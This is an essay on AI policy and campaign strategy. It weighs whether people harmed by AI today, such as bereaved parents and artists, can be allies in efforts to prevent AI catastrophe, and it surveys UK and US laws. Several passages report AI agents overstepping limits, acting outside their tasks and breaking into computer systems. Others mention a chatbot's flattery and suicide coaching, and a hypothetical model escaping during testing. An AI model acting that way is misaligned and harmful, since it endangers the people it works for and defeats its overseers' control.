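Britain's Online Safety Act is probably the most important recent law that bereaved parents helped to pass, and it reaches well beyond the harm that prompted their campaign. Molly Russell died in November 2017, aged 14. In her last six months she saved, liked or shared about 2,100 Instagram posts related to suicide, self-harm or depression. Her father, Ian Russell, spoke publicly in January 2019, and the government published its plan for a regulator that April. In 2022 a coroner concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content". The act became law in October 2023.

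The process had begun a month before her death, when ministers published a first consultation on internet safety. Ian Russell and other bereaved parents kept up the pressure through three changes of prime minister and won new powers, including one that lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, make a platform hand over information about a dead child's use of it when a coroner asks.

The act also requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of terrorism, fraud and other crimes against adults, so it covers a terrorist's instructions for an attack if someone posts them on a social network. Ofcom can fine platforms that break the rules up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. But in 2022, after complaints about free speech, ministers dropped a part of the bill about material that is legal but harmful to adults. They kept the duties to protect children from similar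 material.

The law has reached AI more slowly. Ofcom said in 2024 that the act covered chatbots that search the web and chatbots on sites where users share content with each other, which left some chatbots uncovered. In February 2026, after the Grok scandal, ministers promised to bring all chatbots under the rules on illegal content. A law that began with Instagram may therefore come to govern what a frontier developer's chatbot can say. It still wouldn't govern how the developer trains a model or tests it internally. If a system escaped during a test, the law wouldn't apply, because the system wouldn't have published anything on a platform.

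Britain dealt with catastrophic risk separately. The government announced what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023, a week after the Online Safety Act became law. Researchers and officials had argued for the institute without any victims. It is devoted to the most dangerous capabilities, but the government gave it no legal power to make a company hand over a model. The parents won a regulator that can impose enormous fines, but its work mostly doesn't concern catastrophe. Labour promised in 2024 to regulate the companies building the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the time the act's child-safety duties took effect in July 2025, nearly eight years after Molly Russell's death. I wouldn't blame the Online Safety Act for that delay, since ministers also wanted to attract AI investment and avoid a quarrel with Washington.

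### The vote that saved state AI laws

The largest American alliance so far came together to stop a law that Republicans in Congress proposed in 2025. The proposal would have prevented states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Frontier developers had the most to gain from preemption, because several states were considering rules on catastrophic risk and Congress was not close to passing any.

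Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* lists lawmakers, governors, consumer advocates and child-safety groups among the opponents of blocking state AI laws. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had also objected. The decisive senator was Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which has many musicians and a law that protects their voices from AI imitation. At the end of June, she agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the proposal's sponsor. It would have lasted five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses, unless those laws placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

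Child-safety groups and others replied that the exception would undo the exemption, because a company could call almost any child-safety law a burden. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates opposition to the moratorium, since Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost.

Defeating the moratorium did more to prevent catastrophe than anything else present claimants have helped to do. The moratorium would have discouraged or blocked both SB 53, which California passed that September, and the RAISE Act, which New York's governor signed in December. Few of the people defending Tennessee's musicians were thinking about pathogens, but in terms of the six tests, their remedy overlapped with the safety advocates' because both depended on states keeping the right to legislate.

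We can't tell how much the claimants contributed, since Republican governors had their own reasons to defend their states' powers. Leicht credits the populist right, especially Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. He adds that senators believed the opposition was genuine because safety groups hadn't organised it, and that PauseAI's part was tiny by comparison. On this account, the alliance succeeded because nobody had tried to turn it into a movement about catastrophe.

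### Offering child safety in exchange

Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported a second attempt at preemption in November 2025, which also failed. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Supporters of preemption learned from the first vote, and most proposals since December have included something for the claimants who helped to defeat the first one.

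| Proposal | Offered to present claimants | State rules on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Blackburn and Cruz's compromise, June 2025 | Exemptions for child safety and likeness, with a loophole | Frozen for five years |
| Trump's executive order, December 2025 | A promise not to override child-safety laws in later legislation | Open to challenge in court |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Protection for children and against digital replicas | Overridden if they impose "undue burdens" |
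| Senate talks, June 2026 | Federal laws on children's online safety and digital replicas | Could survive if the package didn't cover the subject |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Exemption for laws protecting minors | No new state duties on transparency, audits or incident reports |
| Planned rewrite, November 2026 | The same exemption | Stronger state rules survive |

In March 2026, Blackburn proposed a bill that combined preemption with protections for what a conservative activist had called the "4 Cs": children, creators, conservatives and communities. Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, presents the bill as an attempt to overcome the resistance that had defeated the moratorium. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* describes a similar plan in the House to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety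 bills.

In June, White House officials met children's online safety groups to discuss the bills those groups wanted. The package under negotiation included the Kids Online Safety Act, while the NO FAKES Act, on digital replicas, would have pleased performers. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, notes that free speech groups objected. Blackburn's office said that only state laws on the subjects in the package would be preempted, so her version might have spared state laws on catastrophe. Another bargain could easily be broader. A child-safety group that accepted a broader one would get most of what it had campaigned for and have little reason to keep defending SB 53.

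Meanwhile, two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, were writing a bill about AI catastrophe. Their draft, published in June, would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, while leaving them free to regulate its use. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the largest frontier developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. These federal duties would also have expired after three years. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

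The distinction between building and using AI also divides the claimants. Most laws about chatbots, deepfakes and dismissal concern how people use AI, so those claimants would keep their state laws. Advocates worried about catastrophe need rules about how companies build AI. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, was narrower but divided the two groups in much the same way. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the bill would stop states from creating new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, but would spare protections for minors.

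Then the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Trahan now proposes "floor preemption", under which a state law survives if it protects people more than federal law does. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she has not released the full text. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that the new version would require audits of companies that use AI to build better AI, and that Obernolte has not agreed to it.

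Sympathetic victims have so far won little for themselves from Congress. CBN News' *Parents Should Warn Kids About Robot 'Stranger Danger' After Chatbot Suicide Coaching* notes that more than a year after Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia testified, legislators have considered numerous chatbot bills and passed none. McCoy's constituencies evidently find it easier to stop a bad bill than to pass a good one.

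### Whether victims helped to pass laws on catastrophe

Experts influenced SB 53 more than victims did. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked a group of academics for advice, and Senator Scott Wiener based much of SB 53 on their report. The law requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who warn of catastrophic danger. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

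SB 53's definition of catastrophe excludes almost everyone with a claim today. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. If a chatbot contributed to a hundred suicides in separate conversations, they would not count together as one catastrophe. The bereaved families therefore gained almost nothing for themselves from the law.

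One of its sponsors, Encode, however, began with a present harm. Sneha Revanur founded the group in 2020 to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk-scoring algorithms, which she thought would be biased. Encode later sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. Concern about a present harm thus led to action on catastrophic risk through an organisation, though its members were young activists, not people whom an algorithm had kept in jail. Artists also helped with SB 1047. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, supported it, and more than a hundred Hollywood figures urged Newsom to sign it, but he vetoed it.

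In December 2025, more than 150 parents wrote to New York Governor Kathy Hochul, asking her to sign the RAISE Act without changes. The Verge reported that some of them had lost children after harm involving chatbots or social media. The advocacy groups ParentsTogether Action and the Tech Oversight Project organised the letter. Hochul signed the act about a week later, but only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53.

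The letter shows that bereaved parents will support a law on AI catastrophe that does little for their own claims, but not that they changed the outcome. Hochul was already negotiating over the bill, and she made the changes they had asked her not to make. The parents may have made it harder for her to veto the bill, but only people in her office would know.

Illinois' SB 315 also addresses catastrophe directly, but its text doesn't show who persuaded legislators to support it. As the example of the New York parents shows, a law's subject is a poor guide to who supported it. Witness lists and sponsors' correspondence would be better evidence.

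In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia tried to cover both subjects in one bill. HB 286 would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and, for popular chatbots that children might use, a child-protection plan. A House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died. Adding child protection did not make the frontier rules acceptable to the White House, even in a state that votes Republican. The fight did not stop Fiefia from beating a sitting state senator in the June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%.

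Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill. However, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he now thinks states should handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. That arrangement is sensible if Congress acts, but otherwise states will go on passing laws for present victims while nobody is responsible for preventing catastrophe.

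### Who has signed and marched

Joseph Gordon-Levitt, one of the actors who signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, has also argued that AI companies should pay the people whose work they train on. But people signed as individuals, so the actors' signatures did not commit any union to the statement.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, went further because organisations signed it. Its demands include a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public accepts it. The signatories include SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO. Two groups founded by bereaved parents, Parents RISE! and David's Legacy Foundation, also signed, though they formed in response to harm from social media and cyberbullying rather than chatbots. So did Pause AI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute,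 which all campaign about extinction. Signing takes little effort, and the teachers' union has kept its training partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic, so the declaration is better evidence of goodwill than of commitment.

Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, expects such alliances to work through the law. He argues that once a government requires companies to test chatbots before children use them, people will ask why the test doesn't also cover bioweapons. The Online Safety Act offers some support, since it spread from children to other subjects, but those were still things that people post online, and bioweapons testing is a longer step. Anthony Aguirre, another founder of the institute, has since helped to create the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations and a programme for coordinating policy. The coalition's other co-founders include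 Frank McCourt, whose Project Liberty works on people's control over their own data.

The best evidence against Leicht's prediction is a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Its signers included the children's online safety group Common Sense Media, the youth group Design It For Us and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They asked for binding federal safety standards on advanced AI, mandatory independent audits and a guarantee that states could go further. They called these the minimum and put catastrophe ahead of present harm, mentioning extra rules on children's chatbots only as one of several other measures that deserve attention.

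The timing suggests why. The signatories began with the summer's incidents involving AI agents. A Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state laws was also circulating that week, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Because a frontier AI bill was already being considered, the child-safety groups gave up little by putting catastrophe first. They also have other possible allies. In January, Common Sense Media joined OpenAI in backing a proposed California ballot measure on children's use of chatbots.

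Some of these groups have also gone to court. One of the four plaintiffs in the November suit against five frontier developers is Heat Initiative, which campaigns against the sexual abuse of children online. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* quotes Heat Initiative's chief executive, Brooke Istook, who argues that children have already suffered because companies put profit before safety, and that the same companies are now racing to build systems they admit they may not control. The plaintiffs want a freeze on new models, which would do more to prevent catastrophe than to address any harm to children so far. But Heat Initiative speaks for victims and is not made up of them, and a judge may be reluctant to stop a whole industry at its request.

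Street protests are still small. In early 2026, PauseAI and Pull the Plug, a new group that concentrates on present harms, marched together past AI companies' offices in London. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* puts the crowd at about 300 at its peak, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. Picture-book illustrators carried a flag reading "AI is the thief of everything", and many marchers talked about data centres and water. PauseAI kept its own sign-up page and its own demand, to slow down frontier development, while Pull the Plug asked for citizens' assemblies with binding powers. The illustrators could therefore march without endorsing any claim about extinction, and PauseAI had an audience roughly ten times its usual size.

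## Choosing a claimant and running the campaign

A campaign with a small budget has to decide whose story to tell first and whose demand to lobby for. The table shows each claimant group's score on each of the six tests, from 0 (clear failure) to 3 (strong pass). The scores are judgements, and someone else with the same evidence could reasonably change many of them by a point.

| Claimants | Visible injury | Traceable to a frontier developer | Organised voice | Demands after payment | Shared cause | Overlapping remedy |
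|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot families | 3, named victims and transcripts | 3, OpenAI trained and ran ChatGPT | 2, parents speak but lawyers organise | 2, some want outside checks | 2, rushed tests and training for approval | 1, age checks might satisfy most |
| Deepfake targets | 2, clear, but showing it repeats the harm | 2, Grok yes, most apps no | 2, mostly charities and prosecutors | 1, a repaired product meets most demands | 2, open models lose their safeguards | 1, removal rules ignore training |
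| Displaced workers | 1, AI's part is disputed | 1, the employer decides | 3, unions | 3, a career outlasts severance | 1, only through slow disempowerment | 1, retraining is easier to win than a halt |
| Data labelers | 2, clear where there is a diagnosis | 2, through contractors | 1, new and short of money | 3, safe and secure work | 2, hurried ratings mislead models | 1, better pay might satisfy most |
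| Artists and writers | 2, copying is provable, lost income is not | 3, developers copied the work | 3, guilds and publishers | 1, many want only a fair price | 1, a licensed model is as dangerous | 1, inspection of data helps, payment doesn't |
| Data-centre neighbours | 2, noise and bills, though most opponents live far away | 1, utilities and landlords intervene | 3, hundreds of groups | 2, some object at any price | 0, a safe model hums as loudly | 1, lost sites cause short delays |
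| Targets of AI agents | 1, good records but small losses | 3, OpenAI set the tasks in two of three cases | 1, no shared organisation | 2, records and new law | 3, systems acted outside their task | 2, containment helps, faster reporting helps less |

Deepfake targets score 2 for traceability based on Grok and 2 for shared cause based on the nudify apps, so no single deepfake campaign would score 2 on both.

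The ranking depends on how much the tests about catastrophe (shared cause and overlapping remedy) count.

| Claimants | Justice tests (out of 12) | Catastrophe tests (out of 6) | Sum | Sum with catastrophe tests tripled | Justice × catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot families | 10 | 3 | 13 | 19 | 30 |
| Targets of AI agents | 7 | 5 | 12 | 22 | 35 |
| Data labelers | 8 | 3 | 11 | 17 | 24 |
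| Artists and writers | 9 | 2 | 11 | 15 | 18 |
| Deepfake targets | 7 | 3 | 10 | 16 | 21 |
| Displaced workers | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 | 16 |
| Data-centre neighbours | 8 | 1 | 9 | 11 | 8 |

Chatbot families lead when all six tests count equally. The targets of AI agents overtake them once shared cause and overlapping remedy each count more than 1.5 times as much as each other test. Someone who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe should probably multiply the total for those two tests by the total for the other four, because adding the totals lets sympathy for a group make up for its having little to do with catastrophe. Multiplying also puts the targets of AI agents ahead, but if a court ordered independent checks of ChatGPT, the families' remedy score might rise from 1 to 2, putting them back in front by 40 to 35.

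People who want to pursue these claims for their own sake can ignore the catastrophe tests. They should also be wary of the justice scores, which measure how well a group could sustain a public campaign, not how badly a company treated the group's members. Labelers, for example, score 1 for organisation partly because they are poor, but their poverty is a reason to help them.

A campaign may be able to feature more than one group. The families' greatest strengths as claimants offset the main weaknesses of the targets of AI agents, and Engagious used both kinds of harm in its second script.

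### How much concern has to carry over

A message about a present harm can do more against catastrophe than a message about extinction, even if most of the effort it raises goes elsewhere. Suppose it mobilises *a* people and a share *s* of their effort reaches catastrophic risk. An extinction message mobilises *b* people, all of whose effort does. The present-harm message wins when

$$a \times s > b \quad \text{or} \quad s > \frac{b}{a}$$

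As an illustration, the index from Social Change Lab's British trial was 58 for job losses, 38 for damage to relationships and 14 for extinction. With these values, *s* must exceed 24% for job losses and 37% for damage to relationships.

Nobody has measured *s*. If half the people recruited over job losses took part in later campaigns, and half of those campaigns concerned frontier models, *s* would be 25%, which barely passes. Some recruits will never accept the larger argument. One reader replied to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a technology founder's essay that relies on the British index. That reader would join a movement about visible harms but not one solely about extinction, because they think the arguments for extinction risk are wrong. Such a person's effort would go toward preventing catastrophe only if the movement's demands covered it.

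The thresholds also assume that a score of 58 means about four times as much mobilisation as a score of 14. This is true only if zero on the index means no mobilisation, and the essay doesn't explain the scale. If a score of zero represents 20 points of mobilisation, the comparison is 78 to 34 and the threshold for job losses rises to 44%. If mobilisation starts at a score of 10, the comparison is 48 to 4 and the threshold falls to 8%.

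The American message test can't provide better ratios. Trippenbach and colleagues call their best-and-worst scores "interval-level data", meaning that the gaps between scores are meaningful but the ratios are not. Sawtooth Software's *MaxDiff Analyzer*, a manual for software that analyses such tests, also warns that a raw score of 2 does not mean twice the preference of a score of 1. The manual allows such statements once the software has converted the scores into probabilities of choice.

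Cadwell (2013), in *Counts may be ratio but not importance*, disputes even that. He imagines three lists of ten objects that have the same order by weight but very different weights. Picking the heaviest and lightest of any four objects gives the same answers for all three lists, so the answers can't reveal the weights. People choose less consistently than scales do, and their inconsistency gives some information about how close two messages are. But Cadwell also notes that the ratio between two items depends on what else is on the list.

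The calculation also leaves out effort that a campaign takes from existing work. If a policy analyst who used to read frontier bills now spends half her week on chatbot bills, catastrophe prevention has lost that time whatever the new recruits do. Call the lost effort *D*, in the same units as *a* and *b*. The condition becomes

$$s > \frac{b + D}{a}$$

If *D* is 10, the threshold rises to 41% for job losses and 63% for relationships. If *D* is above 44, a campaign on job losses would be a net loss even if all its recruits' effort went toward preventing catastrophe. *D* could easily be large, since one experienced lobbyist may be worth thousands of petition signatures. *D* stays close to zero if an organisation hires new people for the present-harm campaign with money it could not have raised otherwise.

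### Asking the claimants first

The campaign should talk to claimants before it writes its demand, or it will only be asking for their endorsement. It needs to know what they want changed, what they would refuse to support, and whether they accept the link between their case and AI catastrophe. Charbel Habib, who expects AI to help cure cancer, might well support outside testing but reject a halt to development. Someone with no stake in the answers should ask these questions, because a grieving parent may find it hard to refuse people who have been kind to them.

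If the claimants reject the link between their harm and AI catastrophe, they and the campaign can still back the same demand, but the campaign can't present their case as a warning of catastrophe while they appear publicly with it.

Claimants who are suing should also speak to their lawyers first. The company's lawyers may be able to obtain the claimants' messages to an outside campaign, and a parent who signs a statement about human extinction makes it easier for the defence to describe the lawsuit as political.

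### Choosing a demand that serves both

Outside testing, incident reporting, liability and whistleblower protection could each help present claimants and reduce catastrophic risk, but only with the right wording.

| Demand | Wording that mainly serves claimants | Wording that serves both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Tests of how chatbots treat children | Tests for self-harm, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, before release and before risky internal use |
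| Incident reporting | A yearly count of referrals to crisis services | Prompt reports of deaths, serious injuries and unauthorised actions by agents, including during tests |
| Liability | Damages for harm to minors | Liability for any serious harm that adequate safeguards would have prevented, with compulsory insurance |
| Whistleblower protection | The right to discuss pay and conditions | Protection for employees and contractors, including labelers, who report any serious danger |

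*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* predicts that testing, reporting and independent oversight will partly overlap with what frontier models need, but its summary of the argument calls this overlap "the least proven claim here". The overlap depends on details that may be easy for a legislator to change.

A demand that covers present and future harms in one definition is harder to split than one that lists them separately. For example, campaigners could ask California to widen SB 53's single-incident rule so that developers must also report separate deaths that share a cause. The families would then benefit from the law and have a reason to defend it.

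The demand should also name its enforcer and the penalty. Conservatives in Engagious's focus groups were more receptive to specific interventions than to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that officials would enforce them badly.

### Stating the link accurately

In the families' cases, a campaign can compare the training error behind ChatGPT's flattery with the errors that researchers fear in more capable systems, but it can't say that the model had a plan or that the withdrawn update killed Adam Raine. Until a court decides, the campaign should attribute any claim that ChatGPT caused a death to the family who made it. In the case of the Medicare breach, the campaign can go further and say that OpenAI did not control its agent.

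Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be". People judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind, so one well-known death can make such deaths seem more frequent than they are. If a campaign relies on that mistake, an opponent can correct it with a single statistic. The campaign would do better to give the figures itself and argue that even a rare death matters if the company could have prevented it.

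Some wording can reduce concern about catastrophe. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends describing AI as a social justice issue, with real examples from policing, child welfare and health insurance. In focus groups, this moved the conversation away from AI as an existential threat and towards preventing harm. Telling people that AI processes data and isn't conscious also seemed to reassure participants who had feared that it would take over. The institute considers this a success, because it thinks such fears hide the part people play in designing and using AI. If a leaflet from a campaign against catastrophe had the same effect, it would divert concern away from the danger the campaign wants to prevent.

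The evidence for this effect is limited. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports 8,255 participants across all its methods, but the shift away from existential threat appeared in the focus groups, which were only part of the research. The work also ended in August 2024, before the public had heard of AI agents breaking into computer systems. Campaigners can still avoid the problem by agreeing that AI has no feelings without saying that its developers control it, since an agent does not have to be conscious to break into a government computer.

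### Planning for a settlement

A claimant who sues may settle, as Megan Garcia did, and the campaign should assume that the terms will require the claimant to stay silent. Before any offer arrives, the family and the campaign should agree in writing on what happens to existing speeches, films and photographs. Court filings and testimony to legislators usually stay public, so the campaign can keep citing them without asking the claimant to break an agreement.

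The decision to settle must belong to the claimant. American rules of professional conduct require a lawyer to follow the client's decision, even when someone else pays the fees. A campaign that funds a lawsuit should accept this openly and never make its help depend on refusing an offer. It may ask the claimant to seek the release of documents as a term of the settlement, but the claimant may need the money more. The campaign can best protect itself by working with several claimants and making a demand that doesn't depend on any of their lawsuits.

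### Whose grief it is

Trippenbach and colleagues write that the idea of a chatbot leading a child to suicide "strikes an emotional note of rare, shrill purity". They call such deaths tragic and aim to prevent worse harm, but a parent whose son died this way might read that sentence and feel that strangers had assessed his death for its effect on an audience.

In *Hiroshima Notes* (1965), the novelist Kenzaburō Ōe printed a letter saying that people in Hiroshima did not like to display their misery as "data" for the movement against nuclear weapons or any other political struggle. The atomic bomb survivors who founded Nihon Hidankyo chose to speak, and their testimony was invaluable, but they could not consent for survivors who preferred silence.

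Other bereaved people want a death to serve a larger cause. After white men murdered her 14-year-old son Emmett in Mississippi in 1955, Mamie Till-Mobley insisted on an open coffin so that everyone could see what they had done. She then spoke to large crowds for the NAACP, the main American civil rights organisation. When its leaders cancelled a tour after a dispute over her fee, she wrote that she had set out "to trade the blood of my child for the betterment of my race" and did not want to stop, but the organisation controlled the tour. A campaign should agree with a parent on payment and control of appearances before the first speech, and it shouldn't treat a request for money as proof of bad faith.

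Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980, after a drunk driver killed her 13-year-old daughter. In 2002, long after she had left, she said the group had become far more "neo-prohibitionist" than she had wanted, and that she had started it to deal with drunk driving, not alcohol. Advocates worried about AI catastrophe would call a similar broadening of a campaign carry-over, but Lightner saw it as a departure from what she had asked people to support.

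Claimants have to consent to the campaign's purpose as well as to the use of their names. A campaign whose main aim is to prevent AI catastrophe should say so at the first meeting, and ask for consent again whenever its aim changes. Claimants should be able to review what the campaign publishes about them and, without giving a reason, withdraw permission for future use of their story. Someone whose child died last month may not be ready to decide, and the campaign can wait until they are.

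Even a family's full consent does not answer the objection that their claim deserves support whether or not it helps anyone else. A campaign can partly answer it by spending some money and staff time on what the claimants want for themselves, and by continuing to help them if their story stops being useful. If it can't do this, it should call the arrangement a limited alliance, not solidarity.

### Signs of diversion

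Social Change Lab complained in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that protests against particular AI harms had remained "disparate and localized" and had not taken on larger systemic risks. A campaign can tell whether the same is happening to it by recording its starting position and checking a few things every month.

The clearest sign of diversion is that legislators drop the provisions on catastrophe in committee and keep the rest. Comparing successive drafts will show this, along with less obvious changes, such as replacing "AI system" with "companion chatbot" or limiting an audit to products for children. Deletion alone doesn't prove diversion, because the same legislators might have rejected a separate catastrophe bill. The evidence is stronger if the legislators offer the claimants something in return, or if the campaign's allies don't object to the cut.

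A campaign can check its timesheets and budgets to see how much of its work still concerns frontier models. If it had four people working on frontier bills and now has two, it has less capacity for that work, even if its mailing list has doubled. In its speeches and press releases, catastrophe may also move from the main demand to the last paragraph and then disappear.

The campaign can best estimate *s* from what its recruits do. If 1,000 people join over a chatbot death and 150 later write to a legislator about testing unreleased models, the rate for that action is 15%. Some of the 150 would have written anyway, so the campaign should compare its recruits with similar people it did not recruit. It should also check whether donations and attendance fall after a child-safety law passes, which would suggest closure unless the fall only reflects the school holidays.

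The campaign needs to decide in advance what it will do if these signs appear. If a bill loses its frontier provisions, the campaign could withdraw its endorsement but promise not to oppose the bill. Trying to defeat a bill that would protect children because it no longer protects anyone from catastrophe would betray the claimants and probably end the alliance.

### Signs of partisan capture

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* warns that once AI safety becomes one party's cause, the other party will turn against it, and cites American climate politics as an example. Warning signs before a final vote include sponsors coming from only one party, candidates using the campaign's slogan to attack opponents, and polls showing support rising among one party's voters while falling among the other's.

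Campaigning on data centres carries the most obvious partisan risk in the United States. The Contentious Politics of AI Network observed early in 2026 that the Democratic Party was increasingly presenting itself as the party opposed to data centres, though Democrats disagreed among themselves and Republicans were also divided over AI. Democrats have since won elections in which some of their candidates promised to pause construction. A campaign that put data-centre neighbours first could therefore lose Republican support for rules on frontier AI, even if it never mentioned either party.

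Capture may take a different form in Britain. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* reports that voters who have left Labour since 2024 are more worried about AI than those who stayed. They tend to move to Reform UK, on the right, if they don't trust the state to act, and to the Greens, on the left, if they do. This doesn't show that worry about AI changed anyone's vote, because it may accompany other discontents. But a demand for a powerful new regulator might appeal to voters who moved to the Greens and repel those who moved to Reform, even though both groups are worried. A campaign can test for this before it commits to a demand by asking supporters of each party about the exact demand and who would enforce it.
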